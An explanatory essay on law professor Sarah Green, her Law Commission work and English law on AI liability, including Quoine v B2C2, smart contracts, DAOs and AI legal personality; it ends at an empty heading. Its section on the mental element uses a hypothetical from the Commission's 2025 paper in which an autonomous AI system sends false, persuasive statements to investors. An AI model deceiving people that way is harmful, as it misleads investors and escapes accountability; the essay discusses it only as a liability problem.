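# Sarah Green on artificial intelligence, liability and law reform

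## Sarah Green, the Law Commission and the 2025 paper on AI

Sarah Green is a professor of private law. From January 2020 to September 2024 she was Commissioner for Commercial and Common Law at the Law Commission, the independent statutory body that reviews the law of England and Wales and recommends reforms. She has worked mostly on digital assets and smart contracts (agreements that a computer program carries out in whole or in part), and to a lesser extent on artificial intelligence. On 31 July 2025, ten months after she left, the Law Commission published a discussion paper, "AI and the Law". The paper deals with liability, a subject close to her own, but it is not her work and is not evidence of what she thinks.

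Green worked in software before she became a legal academic. In *Smart law*, a March 2020 interview with the barristers' magazine *Counsel*, she described her first job, at the consultancy Accenture, as "essentially a coder". After three weeks at a "Code School" in Chicago, she built websites for Sony's PlayStation 2. By 2020 she thought her knowledge of coding was long out of date, but believed she still understood its "logical architecture". According to the University of Bristol's *Professor Sarah Green appointed as new Law Commissioner* (2019), she lectured at Birmingham from 2001 to 2010, then became Professor of the Law of Obligations at Oxford, and moved to Bristol in 2017. The law of obligations covers the duties people owe one another under contracts and for wrongs such as negligence, so she already worked in the field where most questions about compensation for AI harms arise.

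The government announced her appointment in August 2019, for a five-year term starting on 1 January 2020, according to PoliticsHome's *New Commissioners announced at the Law Commission*. Her brief included keeping the Commission up to date on AI, bioethics, cybercrime and big data. She left about three months before her term ended. Since then she has practised as an arbitrator and mediator at Newmans Row, specialising in crypto and blockchain disputes, according to *Sarah Green*, a profile on the Society for Computers and Law's site. She is also a consultant to the law firm CMS on subjects including digital assets and AI, and a member of the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce (UKJT), an industry-led group backed by the Ministry of Justice that publishes non-binding statements on how English law applies to new technology.

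### How the Law Commission works

Under the *Law Commissions Act 1965*, the Lord Chancellor, who is also the justice minister, appoints a Chair and four other Commissioners. The Chair must be a judge of the High Court or the Court of Appeal. Each of the other four leads a team in one broad field, and Green's was commercial and common law. According to *Inside Modern Law Reform* (2023), the Law Commission's book about its methods, a typical project has a lawyer or two and at least one research assistant, and a Commissioner commonly runs five or six projects at once.

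The Law Commission's projects come either from a programme it agrees with government every few years or from a minister's request. Under a 2010 protocol, it takes on a project only if government has formally declared a serious intention to reform the law in that field. The Commission received around 500 submissions for the programme launched in September 2025, and the Commissioners chose ten new projects from them, according to its *14th programme*.

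Once a project starts, the team settles its scope with the government department concerned and studies the existing law. It then publishes a consultation paper that explains the law, identifies problems and usually makes provisional proposals. Anyone may respond, typically within three months. The team reviews the responses and writes a final report with recommendations, sometimes including a draft bill. The government decides whether to accept the recommendations, but only Parliament can enact any new statute they require.

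CMS credits Green with responsibility for three statutes: the Electronic Trade Documents Act 2023 and two Acts from 2025, the Arbitration Act and the Property (Digital Assets etc) Act. She led the Law Commission's work behind these Acts, but Parliament passed them, two of them after she had left the Commission.

The Law Commission is following its usual sequence in a current project that covers AI. The project, which began after Green's time there, concerns product liability, the law on compensation for harm from defective products. The Commission published the terms of reference in December 2025 and a full consultation paper on 8 October 2026. One of its provisional proposals would widen the legal definition of "product" to include software and AI systems, even when a customer only downloads them. Responses are due by 14 January 2027, and the Commission expects to publish its final report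 late that year, according to the Law Commission's *Product liability*.

### The 2025 discussion paper

The Law Commission's *AI and the Law* (2025) is a discussion paper and contains no proposals, provisional or final, so it gives ministers nothing to accept or reject. The Commission described it as "intentionally high-level" and less detailed than its usual publications. Its stated aim was to make a wide audience aware of the legal questions AI raises and to help identify the areas most in need of reform. On the day of publication, the news service MLex noted the contrast with the Commission's typical papers in *UK Law Commission highlights AI's impact on law, potential remedies* (2025).

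The paper introduces machine learning and then covers three themes: the autonomy and adaptiveness of AI systems, people's reliance on them, and the data used to train them. It closes with the question of whether some AI systems should one day have legal personality. The paper also gives a practical reason for settling doubts about the law early. A business that cannot tell what it might be liable for may struggle to get insurance, and without insurance a useful project may never start, or an injured person may go without help. Five weeks after the paper appeared, the Law Commission's *Fourteenth programme of law reform* (2025) included two related projects, one on product liability and emerging technologies and one on automated decision making in the public sector.

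The Law Commission names a central team of three for the paper: Laura Burgoyne as team manager, Michael Workman as lead lawyer and Saiba Ahuja as research assistant. Workman was on secondment from a law firm, which describes him as a co-author in Steptoe's *AI and the Law*. The three thank seven other people by name, and Green is in neither group.

Green also held no office from which she could have approved the text. Her successor, Solène Rowan, took up the post on 8 September 2025, according to the Law Commission. In the interval, David Hertzell, a former Commissioner, supported the team as Senior Counsel, according to the Law Commission's *Annual Report 2024-25* (2025). The property law post was also empty that July, because Nicholas Hopkins had left at the end of June and his replacement did not start until September. By the Commission's dates, the three Commissioners in office when the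 paper came out were Sir Peter Fraser (the Chair), Penney Lewis and Alison Young.

The only statement in the Law Commission's announcement, *Artificial Intelligence and the Law*, came from Fraser, its Chair. He said that AI was developing rapidly and would affect daily life to a "very considerable" degree, bringing potential harm as well as potential benefits. The laws of England and Wales therefore had to evolve to be "up to the task". He presented the paper as a step towards future reform "where it is required", without saying how much reform that might be. Repeated web searches found no comment by Green on the paper. Her silence does not show what she thinks of it, since a former Commissioner has no duty to review what the Commission publishes after she has left.

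### Five legal terms

Legal personality is the status of being able to hold rights and duties, to sue and to be sued. People and companies have it. If a delivery firm's van knocks down a garden wall, the wall's owner can sue the driver or the firm, but not the van. In English law, an AI system currently has no legal personality either, however sophisticated it is, so anyone it harms has to look for a person or company to sue.

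Fault means blameworthy conduct, such as carelessness or intent. A driver who hits a cyclist while reading a text message is at fault, but one who does so after a sudden and unforeseeable blackout probably is not, and may owe nothing. Many kinds of liability depend on fault, though some do not. Under the Consumer Protection Act 1987, a person whose new kettle bursts and scalds them can claim against its producer by showing that the kettle was defective, without showing that anyone was careless.

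A mental element is a narrower concept. It is the particular state of mind, such as knowledge or intention, that a legal rule requires before it applies. Someone who leaves a restaurant in a stranger's coat, honestly thinking it is their own, is not a thief, because theft requires dishonesty. Most criminal offences and some private claims require a mental element. The 2025 discussion paper raises the difficulty of applying this requirement when a company leaves a task to software and no human knows what the software has done.

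In law, agency is a relationship in which one person acts for another with legal effect. A shop assistant who sells a toaster is an agent, and the contract binds the shop's owner even if the owner knows nothing of the sale. Writers on AI often use the word differently, to mean the capacity to act. A robot vacuum cleaner that finds its own way round a sofa has a little of that capacity, but nobody thinks it can make a contract for its owner.

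A liability gap is a case in which an AI system causes harm and no person or company is legally liable for it. Suppose a phone app identifies a poisonous mushroom as edible, and someone eats it and falls ill. If the developer tested the app with proper care, a claim based on fault may fail. The 1987 Act may not help either, because its rules were written for tangible products and the app is downloaded software. Whether many such gaps exist is disputed, and the 2025 discussion paper treats them as a possibility. An uncompensated harm is not always a defect in the law, since people already suffer many accidents for which nobody has to pay.

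### Evidence for Green's views

Green's own words are the best evidence of her views on AI, but there are few of them, and their date and form affect how much weight they deserve. Her interview with Counsel took place in March 2020, more than two years before ChatGPT was released. In much of the passage on AI the interviewer paraphrases her, so the emphasis may be partly the interviewer's. Direct quotations are safer evidence, though a considered answer about a legal problem deserves more weight than a cheerful line in a press release about her appointment.

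The publications of the team she led are far longer and more careful, but we learn less about her personally from them. A Commissioner leads policy-making on her team's projects and defends the draft before her colleagues, in a peer review that often covers 20 or 30 points and can take a whole day. All the Commissioners then agree the text. The Law Commission insists that they act from a professional standpoint and leave personal beliefs aside. Consultation can also change the result, as it did when Green's team proposed criteria for a new category of property to accommodate digital assets and revised its recommendations because of the responses. Green admitted to Counsel that talking to stakeholders could be frustrating "if it's not what I want them to say". It is fair to infer from a team publication that she thought its reasoning sound enough to defend, but not that she would have written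 the same thing alone.

The date of a publication is a better guide to Green's involvement than the name printed above it. The Law Commission's annual report for 2024-25 has "Commissioner: Professor Sarah Green" at the head of her team's chapter, but that chapter includes a consultation paper on friendly societies from March 2025, six months after she left.

Group documents are the weakest evidence of Green's own opinions. *About Sarah Green*, a profile by the legal directory publisher Chambers, states that she "contributed to" the UKJT's report on civil liability for AI harms, evidently the work behind the legal statement that the group issued in July 2026. It doesn't specify which parts she wrote, argued for or merely accepted. Simon (2026) reports in *AI and its impact on private law, liability, causation, proximity and other* that Michael Workman, the lead lawyer on the 2025 discussion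 paper, and the barrister Jacob Turner helped to assemble the UKJT's draft. Any resemblance between the discussion paper and the UKJT's statement may well come from Workman. A passage in the statement can support a claim about Green's opinion only where she has made the same point elsewhere under her own name.

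## What Green has said about AI and about preparing the law for new technology

Green made her fullest public remarks about AI in a March 2020 interview with Counsel. She told the interviewer, the barrister Oliver Sanders QC, that her mission was to make the law more "accessible, effective and relevant for the digital age".

Sanders writes that Green "sets great store by" Bill Gates's saying that people overestimate how much will change in the next two years, underestimate how much will change in the next ten, and should not let themselves be "lulled into inaction". This is sensible advice for a law reformer, because a project can take years to get from a first consultation to an Act. If the Law Commission waits until everybody is using a technology, its reforms will come late. Gates was also warning against expecting too much too soon, which fits Green's later caution about legislation.

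Her most specific worry about AI concerned recruitment. Her "wish list" of subjects that the Commission might be asked to examine included product liability for faulty software and the use of AI in hiring and in disclosure (the stage of a lawsuit at which each side hands over relevant documents). She cited studies by the Oxford Internet Institute, which had found that selection algorithms can pick up past discrimination from historical data and entrench it. For example, if a firm trains a program on the CVs of people it hired over the past 20 years, most of them men, the program may learn to mark down women's CVs even though nobody at the firm intended it. Sanders himself adds that who is responsible for such outcomes will matter to developers, employers and applicants, but he reports no answer from Green. Her team's lists of planned publications for the next two years included nothing on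 recruitment.

### The AI incubator

Green had also started what she called an "AI and emerging tech incubator" for the whole Commission, and she hoped to make it a standard stage of every project. Sanders describes it as a resource and a forum, where staff would consider how technology might develop and what problems or solutions it might bring. Green stressed that this mattered well beyond her own team. The criminal lawyers had been looking at cybercrime and the public lawyers at automated vehicles, while she was already thinking about how quantum computers might affect cryptocurrency mining, the computing work that creates new coins.

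The incubator does not appear in either of the Law Commission's next two business plans, even where they describe the Law Reform Manual, an internal guide to good practice that would naturally include a new standard stage. In its *Business Plan 2020-21* (2020), published four months after the interview, the Commission committed to taking part in a conference on how AI and emerging technology affect law reform. In its *Business Plan 2021-22* (2021), it reported that it had been "unable to take forward work" on that objective, although speakers had covered the subject at a staff away day. It also suggested AI and algorithmic decision-making as possible themes for its next programme of projects.

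The first Covid lockdown began within weeks of the interview and upset many of the Commission's plans, so the incubator may have lapsed or continued informally. Nothing in the plans shows that it became the routine step Green wanted. Others at the Commission had taken an interest in the subject before she arrived. In October 2019 it held a conference on drafting, law reform and emerging technology with the Office of the Parliamentary Counsel, whose lawyers draft government bills.

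### AI in place of judges

On 4 May 2023 Green was a commentator at an Oxford colloquium on whether AI should take over the work of judges. The main speaker was Gerald Postema, a legal philosopher whose book *Law's Rule* treats AI as one of the leading challenges to the rule of law. The Institute for Ethics in AI's *AI in the Law or AI in the Place of Law?*, a short piece by the doctoral student Konrad Ksiazek, summarises the discussion. Large language models might one day predict the outcome of a case and write the justification for a fraction of what human judges cost, and Postema asked what would be lost if they did.

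Postema thought that the nature of legal reasoning would change, because a judge deliberates about reasons while a model calculates, predicts and tracks correlations. A model also has no real grasp of values, so it cannot be swayed by empathy, mercy or common sense. Nor can it be accountable for its decisions as a judge can, a point to which Postema gave a good deal of weight. He argued that the rule of law exists to restrain arbitrary power, and that people can restrain power only if they hold decision-makers to account, which takes close bonds between those who rule and those who are ruled. Engineers may be able to show that a program works as they intended, but Postema considered this the wrong kind of assurance. A tenant who loses her home through a bad ruling, for example, needs somebody to answer for it.

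Green wondered whether AI might suit disputes between commercial parties better than other disputes, since efficiency and predictability often matter more there than empathy and mercy. Ksiazek paraphrases her comment in a single sentence, and "wondered" is his word, so she seems to have been raising a possibility. The Oxford Faculty of Philosophy's *Ethics in AI Colloquium* (2023) lists the event as also open to viewers on YouTube, but web searches found no transcript, and she may have added qualifications that the summary leaves out.

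As reported, her suggestion answers only part of Postema's case. Two companies in a dispute over a late cargo may well prefer a quick, predictable ruling to a merciful one, so a judge's lack of empathy matters little to them. But they still need accountability, because a company that loses £5 million has good reason to ask why, and to want someone who must answer for the decision if the reasoning was poor.

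The most promising reply is that commercial parties can consent. Companies already send many disputes to private arbitrators and can agree beforehand to give up appeals on points of law, so perhaps they may also choose a program to decide a dispute. I would not push the comparison very far, though, because an arbitrator is a person whom a court can remove for bias.

A judge's ruling in a commercial case can also become a precedent for people who never consented. Consent is therefore a much stronger argument for AI arbitration between willing companies than for AI in the courts. Ksiazek does not report Green making either argument. Timothy Endicott, another commentator, was hopeful about using computer models to manage a city's traffic flow, but not to decide who is liable for a traffic offence. Under that distinction, a commercial dispute would presumably stay with a human judge.

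### Why smart legal contracts needed no statute

Green's work on other technologies shows more clearly what she meant by preparing the law, because it led to decisions. At first she seemed to expect reform. In the Law Commission's *Annual Report 2019-20* (2020), she wrote that the smart contracts project "considers which reforms are required". When the Commission resumed the project later in 2020, she spoke of "lingering uncertainties" and a "compelling case for reviewing the law", according to the Law Commission's *Adapting English law for the digital revolution*. In November 2021, after a call for evidence, the Commission advised the government that smart legal contracts needed no new statute.

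A smart legal contract is a smart contract that is legally binding. An insurer and a traveller might agree that a program will check flight data and pay out £100 if the plane lands three hours late. English contract law can be applied to such agreements fairly easily because its basic tests are general. A court asks whether the parties reached an agreement and meant it to bind them, and it can apply that test to code as well as to a letter. According to the Law Commission's *Smart contracts*, existing principles apply "in much the same way" as they do to traditional contracts, with some gradual development by judges.

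One such development concerns how courts interpret coded terms. Courts usually ask what a contract's words would mean to a reasonable person. For coded terms, the Commission advised them to ask what the term would mean to a "reasonable coder", Legal Futures reported. The parties can settle many other doubts themselves, for example by agreeing who bears the loss if the code malfunctions or by including a "kill switch" to stop the code.

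Speaking for the Law Commission in its press release *The law of England and Wales can accommodate smart legal contracts*, Green said that the existing framework was "clearly able to facilitate and support" these contracts, which "could revolutionise the way we do business". The advice itself was less sweeping. The Commission doubted that parties could safely use code to create a deed, a formal document with special signing requirements, and wanted more work on which country's courts and laws should govern a dispute when the technology is spread across several countries.

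### Why Parliament passed the two Acts

When a ship takes on cargo, the carrier issues a paper bill of lading, and whoever possesses it can claim the goods. A trader can therefore sell a cargo still at sea by handing over the bill. An electronic trade document could not do the same job because English law held that nobody could possess an intangible thing, and judges could not easily change that rule.

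In the SCL article *Electronic Trade Documents & Digital Assets* (2021), Siobhan McKeering, a lawyer on Green's team, explains why the courts had not changed the law themselves. In *OBG v Allan* (2007), the House of Lords declined to extend conversion, the civil wrong of interfering with someone's possession of goods, to intangible rights. Seven years later, in *Your Response v Datateam*, the Court of Appeal saw powerful arguments for change but had to follow that decision. Three senior judges had suggested that Parliament could reform the law.

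In *Changing English law to recognise digital trade documents*, a 2021 interview with the trade finance publication GTR, Green conceded that legislation was perhaps "not strictly necessary", because commercial parties always find workarounds. Traders could agree by contract to treat an electronic document like a paper one. But such promises lose much of their value when the other side becomes insolvent, and a property right in the cargo is much safer. She saw no justification for the old rule beyond habit.

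Green wanted the smallest change to the law that would work. A United Nations model law treated "control" of an electronic document as equivalent to possession. Green's team preferred to widen the definition of possession, a concept English judges already knew well, and she called this the "least interventionist" route. "We didn't want to fix anything that wasn't broken," she said. The Electronic Trade Documents Act 2023 began as a bill of only seven clauses. A speaker introducing it in the House of Lords described the government's role as "simply to remove an obstacle to progress", according to Parallel Parliament's *All 10 contributions to the Electronic Trade Documents Act 2023*.

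The Property (Digital Assets etc) Act 2025, by contrast, was meant to confirm and support what the courts had already begun to do, which was to treat bitcoin as property. English law traditionally recognised two kinds of personal property: physical objects, and rights such as debts that the owner can enforce by suing. Bitcoin is neither, since nobody can pick it up and nobody owes its holder anything. Clyde & Co's *The Property (Digital Assets etc) Act 2025* (2025) cites a 2023 case in which the Court of Appeal did not challenge the idea that bitcoin is property. The Commission recommended a statute that year.

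Under the 2025 Act's main provision, which is worded negatively, a thing can be the object of personal property rights even if it belongs to neither traditional category. The Act doesn't list the things that qualify. Early's *Professor Sarah Green, Law Commission and D2 Legal Technology* (2024), the description of a podcast interview with Green, credits the judiciary with proposing the negative wording. Courts still have to decide which digital assets count as property and what follows from that. The case for this Act was therefore weaker than the case for the 2023 Act, without which a binding precedent would have continued to hold traders back. The courts would probably have continued in the same direction without the 2025 Act, but with more doubt.

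### Early reform or waiting for the courts

Those who favour early reform can point out that legal doubt can do harm before anyone sues. The Commission suspected that unclear rules on jurisdiction were discouraging people from using new technology, according to SCL's *Law Commission ponders review of a range of tech laws*. Judges must wait for a dispute, and the parties to it then pay for a ruling that benefits everyone else. Legislation is also slow. By 2020 the government had asked for the digital assets work, and the resulting Act became law in December 2025. AI may make the problem larger. The Australian Law Reform Commission speech *The Challenge of AI for Law Reform and the Legal Profession* argues that AI is "a different species of technology" and will probably affect most laws, because it can influence human behaviour on a new scale.

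The argument for waiting is that early statutes depend on guesses. A detailed AI code drafted in 2020 would have predated ChatGPT. Judges work from real facts and can adjust a principle as those facts change. The UKJT concluded in July 2026 that English law can largely deal with AI harms without a special regime, according to SCL's *UKJT says English law already has the tools to address AI harms* (2026). New legislation can also unsettle rules that already work, which was Green's concern about trade documents.

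Her record suggests she favours studying a technology well before its legal problems become common, and legislating where a precedent blocks the courts or where a short statute can settle a doubt that is holding people back. She was content to leave the law on contracts to judges and the parties. None of this amounts to support for a broad AI statute drafted in advance, though she has not publicly ruled one out.

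These examples are only a partial guide to AI. Traders and crypto investors mostly choose to use the technology, and they can often deal with the risks by contract. The job applicants Green worried about in 2020 have no chance to negotiate an algorithm's terms beforehand. Waiting for the courts is also much harder on them, because they may never learn that an algorithm rejected them and so may not know they have a case.

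## Agency, fault and legal personality

Even a job applicant who discovers that an algorithm rejected them may face a further difficulty, because many legal rules depend on what somebody knew or intended. When a program acts unsupervised, perhaps nobody knew about the particular act. A court then has to decide whose knowledge counts, which might be that of the person who wrote the program, the person who switched it on, or the company that profits from it. Much of Green's 2020 interview with Counsel was about this problem, because a court in Singapore had ruled on it the week before.

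### The trades in Quoine v B2C2

The facts come from the Singapore Court of Appeal's decision in *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020). Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange and did about 98% of its market-making, the constant offers to buy and sell that keep a market active. It set its offers with a program that fetched prices from other exchanges. On 13 April 2017 Quoine changed several passwords but forgot to update this program, which lost access to outside prices and stopped making new offers. The program sent no error message because the notification setting was off. Over the next six days the exchange's list of offers emptied.

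B2C2, a trading firm incorporated in England and Wales, used software designed almost entirely by its director, Maxime Boonen. The software normally worked out its prices from the 20 best offers on the exchange. In case the list was empty, Boonen had added a fallback price of 10 bitcoin for one ether, another cryptocurrency. The going rate was about 0.04 bitcoin.

On 19 April the shortage of offers distorted Quoine's calculations, and its system treated two customers who had borrowed ether as unable to cover their loans. The system automatically bought ether on their behalf at the best price available, which by then was B2C2's fallback price. In 13 trades B2C2 sold about 309 ether for 3,092 bitcoin, when the ether's market value was roughly 12 bitcoin. Quoine cancelled the trades the next day. B2C2 sued, relying on a term in the exchange's conditions that made a filled order "irreversible".

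Quoine's main defence was unilateral mistake. Under Singapore law, a contract is void if one party was mistaken about a fundamental term and the other actually knew it. A court can also set a contract aside if the other party had only constructive knowledge, meaning that a reasonable person in its position would have realised, and acted unconscionably. English law is probably narrower. The Singapore judges thought the English authorities were, on balance, against the second, more flexible rule.

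Neither B2C2 nor the two customers knew about the trades when they happened, but that did not prevent a contract. The majority cited a 2007 English case in which insurers were bound by policies that software had issued on their behalf without their knowledge. But the doctrine of mistake was hard to apply, because there was no human negotiator whose knowledge the court could examine.

### What the programmer knew

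Four of the five judges held that the relevant knowledge was the programmer's. B2C2's software was deterministic, meaning the same input always produced the same output. It could not develop its own responses, so the court looked to the person who had chosen its responses in advance. The trial judge had compared the software to a kitchen blender. The knowledge of a blender's user matters because they are using it while it runs, but trading software carries out decisions its programmer made earlier.

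Two academics, Low and Mik, had objected that a programmer cannot know about a mistake that nobody has made yet. The majority replied that he need not foresee the details. They asked whether Boonen knew, or should have known, that only a mistaken person would accept his fallback price, and whether he had set it to take advantage of such a mistake. They also extended the inquiry up to the moment of contract, so a programmer who learns of a mistake after writing the program, and leaves it running to profit, cannot rely on having been innocent when he wrote it.

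Boonen passed this test. He had reduced the fallback from "a very high number" to 50 bitcoin and then to 10, and the trial judge accepted that his main aims were to keep the software running and to protect B2C2 if something unexpected happened. To plan the windfall, he would have had to foresee "a perfect storm of events". The morning after the trades, he emailed Quoine about a "Major Quoine database breakdown" and asked for an urgent call, which he would have been unlikely to do if he had planned the windfall.

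The majority had another reason for rejecting the defence. The customers were mistaken about how the exchange would operate, but not about a term of the contracts, because both programs had produced the prices they were designed to produce. The distinction comes from *Smith v Hughes* (1871), in which a racehorse trainer bought new oats believing them to be old. A buyer who is only wrong about the age of the oats must keep them, even if the seller notices his mistake. He has a defence only if he thinks the seller is promising old oats and the seller knows that he thinks so. B2C2 therefore won its claim for breach of contract, though it lost a separate claim that Quoine held the bitcoin on trust for it.

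### Lord Mance's dissent

Jonathan Mance, a former deputy president of the UK Supreme Court, would have let Quoine cancel the trades. He agreed there was no mistake about a term, but thought the more flexible rule could cover any mistake that was fundamental enough. Any human trader who saw these prices would have known at once that something had gone badly wrong, and B2C2 did know as soon as it looked the next morning. Mance therefore asked what B2C2 would have thought if it had known about the trades as they happened. He thought it unconscionable to insist on keeping the benefit of an obvious mistake after discovering it.

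The majority considered this kind of exercise "wholly artificial" because the parties had chosen to trade through programs and had not bargained for a chance to review the results. This objection has merit, particularly when the trades affect other people. Before Quoine reversed the trades, B2C2's software had resold nearly a third of the bitcoin on nine other exchanges. Nobody argued that these sales prevented cancellation, but similar sales might do so in another case, and traders need to know whether a completed sale is final.

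Mance's approach may prove more useful for AI, however. The majority's method depends on a programmer having chosen the program's responses. A machine learning system develops many of its responses in training, and the engineers who built it may never have considered the situation in which it goes wrong. If a court looks only at what they foresaw, it will often find nothing relevant, and the company using the system will keep its windfall. A court can answer Mance's question without evidence about the code, as long as the error would be obvious to an informed person. The trial judge had expected the law to develop further for a computer that could be said to have "a mind of its own".

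### The questions Green drew from the case

The interviewer wrote in Counsel that Green raised "a number of very interesting questions" about the decision. He listed them by subject:

- how smart contracts are formed;
- whether principles of agency are relevant, and what programmers actually knew or should have known;
- whether courts would enforce a dispute resolution process built into the code;
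- how the doctrine of mistake applies;
- what remedies are available, including rectification (correcting a contract so that it records what the parties agreed) and novation (replacing it with a new one);
- how the classification of these contracts affects which country's courts and laws apply.

He did not report her answers, or whether she preferred the majority or Mance. The list still shows that within days of the judgment she had identified agency and programmers' knowledge as unsettled, and both came up again in the advice her team produced the following year.

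### Mistake and agency in the 2021 advice

The team's 2021 advice on smart legal contracts left existing contract law largely unchanged but suggested that judges adapt the rules on mistake. According to Norton Rose Fulbright's *Smart legal contracts under English law*, the Commission wanted the courts to clarify whose knowledge of a mistake matters, at what time, and whether it must be actual knowledge.

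Jack Castle, a barrister who summarised the Law Commission's advice in 2022, thought it appeared to favour the Singapore majority's answers. Under those answers, judges would look at the programmer's knowledge, and constructive knowledge that the other party would be mistaken about a term would be enough. Castle pointed out that this would broaden the English doctrine, though only for contracts made between programs. The change would give some protection against a programmer who carelessly ignores an obvious risk of error, but it would not have helped Quoine, because the Singapore court found that Boonen lacked even constructive knowledge.

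The advice also discussed agency in a passage about which country's courts can hear a dispute. The Commission thought a court might treat the coder as an agent of one or more of the parties, but it rejected the idea that the program itself could be one, because an agent must have a "mind". The "AI agents" that companies now sell, which can book a hotel or order office supplies, would therefore not be agents in the legal sense.

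This matters less for ordinary purchases. If a firm sets up software to reorder printer paper and the software orders 50 boxes, the firm is probably bound because it chose to make contracts in that way, as the insurers were in the 2007 case. An order that the firm never contemplated, such as 5,000 boxes, is harder. If a human employee had placed it, a court would ask whether the employee had authority or appeared to have it. The Singapore majority held traders to what their programs did "within the ambit of their programmed parameters", but the parameters of a machine learning system are much harder to identify.

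### Green's own article on reading code

One part of the 2021 advice can be traced to Green personally. She began an earlier article, *Smart contracts, interpretation and rectification*, in *Lloyd's Maritime and Commercial Law Quarterly*, with a programmers' joke. A human and a computer are each told to go to the shop for a newspaper and, if there are any eggs, to get a dozen. The human comes back with a newspaper and 12 eggs, and the computer comes back with 12 newspapers.

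Green argued that code has a different logic from ordinary language, so an expert who merely translates it word for word will not help a judge much. She suggested a "reasonable coder" test instead, and expected rectification to become more common. The Commission adopted the test in 2021 and, by Castle's account, also thought that rectification might become more prominent. Green had taken both positions under her own name, so the Commission's advice is good evidence of what she thinks on these points.

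In *Law Commission's Work on Smart Legal Contracts*, Aparajita Arya, a research assistant at the Commission, explained the reasoning behind the reasonable coder test. A reasonable coder can say what the code appeared to be telling the computer to do, which may be quite different from what happened. The alternative was to ask how a functioning computer would understand the code. Because a computer only executes instructions, the code would then always mean whatever it did, and a party could never complain that it had gone wrong.

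The test needs code that a person can read. Castle noted that if the parties agree their terms in low-level machine code, the reasonable coder cannot help interpret them, and the contract may simply mean whatever the program does. Machine learning raises a similar difficulty, because a trained model consists largely of numbers that no coder can read as instructions. Green's solution works far better for a program like Boonen's than for a modern AI system. She has continued to work on the subject, and the University of Bristol's *Professor Sarah Green* lists her chapter "Smart Contracts and the Unexpected", dated 1 June 2026.

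### The mental element in the 2025 discussion paper

After Green left, the Law Commission returned to the question of knowledge in its 2025 discussion paper, this time mainly in criminal law. It gives the example of a company that leaves all its communications with investors to an autonomous AI system. The system adapts to whatever persuades people and starts sending false statements about the company's investments. No employee reads the messages before they go out.

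Under the Financial Services Act 2012, it can be an offence to knowingly or recklessly make a false statement to induce someone to enter certain financial agreements. The AI system cannot commit the offence because it has no legal personality. The company can, but a court will generally need to find a human whose state of mind can be attributed to the company, and nobody there knew that the statements were false. Recklessness would require the company to have been aware of the risk and to have taken it unreasonably. The Commission thought this might also be difficult to prove, because the company may not have foreseen the risk or may have thought it very unlikely.

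The Commission may have overestimated the difficulty of proving recklessness. Elsewhere in the same paper, it says that AI systems are well known to produce false information and that lawyers must check every case such a system cites. A company that lets an AI system write to investors without any checks could hardly claim to be unaware that some of the statements might be untrue. It would have to argue that the risk was reasonable to take, perhaps because it had tested the system thoroughly. Actual knowledge would still be difficult to prove, and where an offence requires it, a company could benefit from not checking what its system writes.

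### DAOs and the limits of existing legal forms

If no person has the necessary knowledge, one option is to make the software itself answerable, which would require giving it legal personality. Green's team addressed a similar-sounding question in a scoping paper published on 11 July 2024. It covered decentralised autonomous organisations (DAOs), which are online organisations that run at least partly by rules written in computer code. DAOs together control billions of dollars of assets.

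In a statement published by the University of Bristol, Green said that DAOs were "difficult to define and to align with existing legal forms". There was even disagreement about what could properly be called a DAO. The paper aimed to analyse the current law and explore how it might develop to accommodate DAOs.

When a group has no clear legal form, its members can lose money. For example, 40 strangers might pool their money online to fund music festivals and vote on spending through a program. If they had formed a company, a caterer with an unpaid bill would normally sue the company, and the members would risk only what they had put in. Without a company, some of the members may have to pay the caterer themselves.

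In *Decentralised autonomous organisations (DAOs)*, the Law Commission nevertheless saw no current need for a special legal entity for DAOs in England and Wales. It preferred to look at existing legal forms first. It suggested reviewing the Companies Act 2006 to see whether companies could make more use of technology in their governance, and doing further work on a new type of non-profit association with limited liability. These were not formal recommendations, because the government had asked the Commission only to describe the law and identify options.

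In reaching these conclusions, the Commission was considering which legal form would suit a DAO, a group of people who use code to organise themselves. AI personhood, meaning whether a piece of software should have rights and duties of its own, is a separate question that Green did not address in her statement. The preference for adapting existing forms resembles her approach to trade documents, but someone could hold it and still think that a very advanced AI system would need something new.

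### Legal personality for AI

The 2025 discussion paper, which presents the Commission's views, addresses AI personhood and calls the idea "perhaps radical". The law can give different kinds of legal person different rights and duties, so an AI system might be able to own property and be sued without having all the rights and duties of a human being. India has granted a form of legal personality to temples, and New Zealand has done so for a river. In 2017 the European Parliament raised the possibility of a new legal category for robots. A group of experts objected in an open letter that this would be legally and ethically inappropriate, and the idea went no further.

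The Commission gave three reasons for granting AI systems legal personality. Doing so could fill gaps in liability, encourage innovation by separating developers from the liabilities of their systems, and even give the systems an incentive to behave safely. But the Commission warned that developers might use AI systems as "liability shields". An AI system would also need its own money for a claim against it to be worth anything, and arranging this would be complicated.

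The argument from innovation and the warning about shields describe the same effect, in which the developer gains by no longer having to pay for the harm its system does, and the injured person may go uncompensated. The argument about incentives is also weak at present. Companies respond to liability because people lose money or jobs when the company has to pay. An AI system would respond only if its developers had trained it to avoid such losses, and they could instead train it to avoid causing harm.

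Legal personality would leave other questions open. The Commission asked which systems should qualify, noting that a spam filter seems an unlikely candidate. It also asked whether qualifying systems should have owners, as companies do, and what standard of care should apply to a system that is better than a human professional at some tasks and worse at others. The Commission was not sure that any existing system was advanced enough to justify the change.

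Two academic papers from autumn 2026 add to the case against AI personality. Jason Allen and Florian Gamper reject both AI personality and the view that AI systems are "mere tools", according to Legal Theory Blog's *Allen & Gamper on Artificial Intelligence, Liability and Agency* (2026). They argue that liability must ultimately rest with people or with existing legal persons such as companies. The type of liability would vary with how transparent, predictable and closely supervised a system is. Ordinary fault-based rules would suit some systems, while others would need strict liability, which does not depend on fault, or an outright ban. Strict liability would avoid much of the search for somebody's knowledge that made Quoine so difficult.

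Claudio Zucca's objection, as summarised in Legal Theory Blog's *Zucca on Personhood for AI Entities* (2026), is that AI entities cost almost nothing to create, so an owner could divide a business among many of them and leave each with very little money. If a firm ran 1,000 delivery robots as separate legal persons with £2,000 each, a pedestrian with a £200,000 injury claim might recover only £2,000, even though the robots held £2 million between them. Many entities would also run on the same model, so one defect could cause harm through all of them at once, and insurers could not rely on good results elsewhere to offset the losses.

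Zucca thinks limited liability for AI entities could work if courts added together the liabilities of entities under common control, and if developers were liable for defects in their models and held enough capital to pay. But much of the compensation would then come from the companies behind the AI, and injured people could sue those companies without any new kind of legal person.

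## Whether AI harms can go without a liable party

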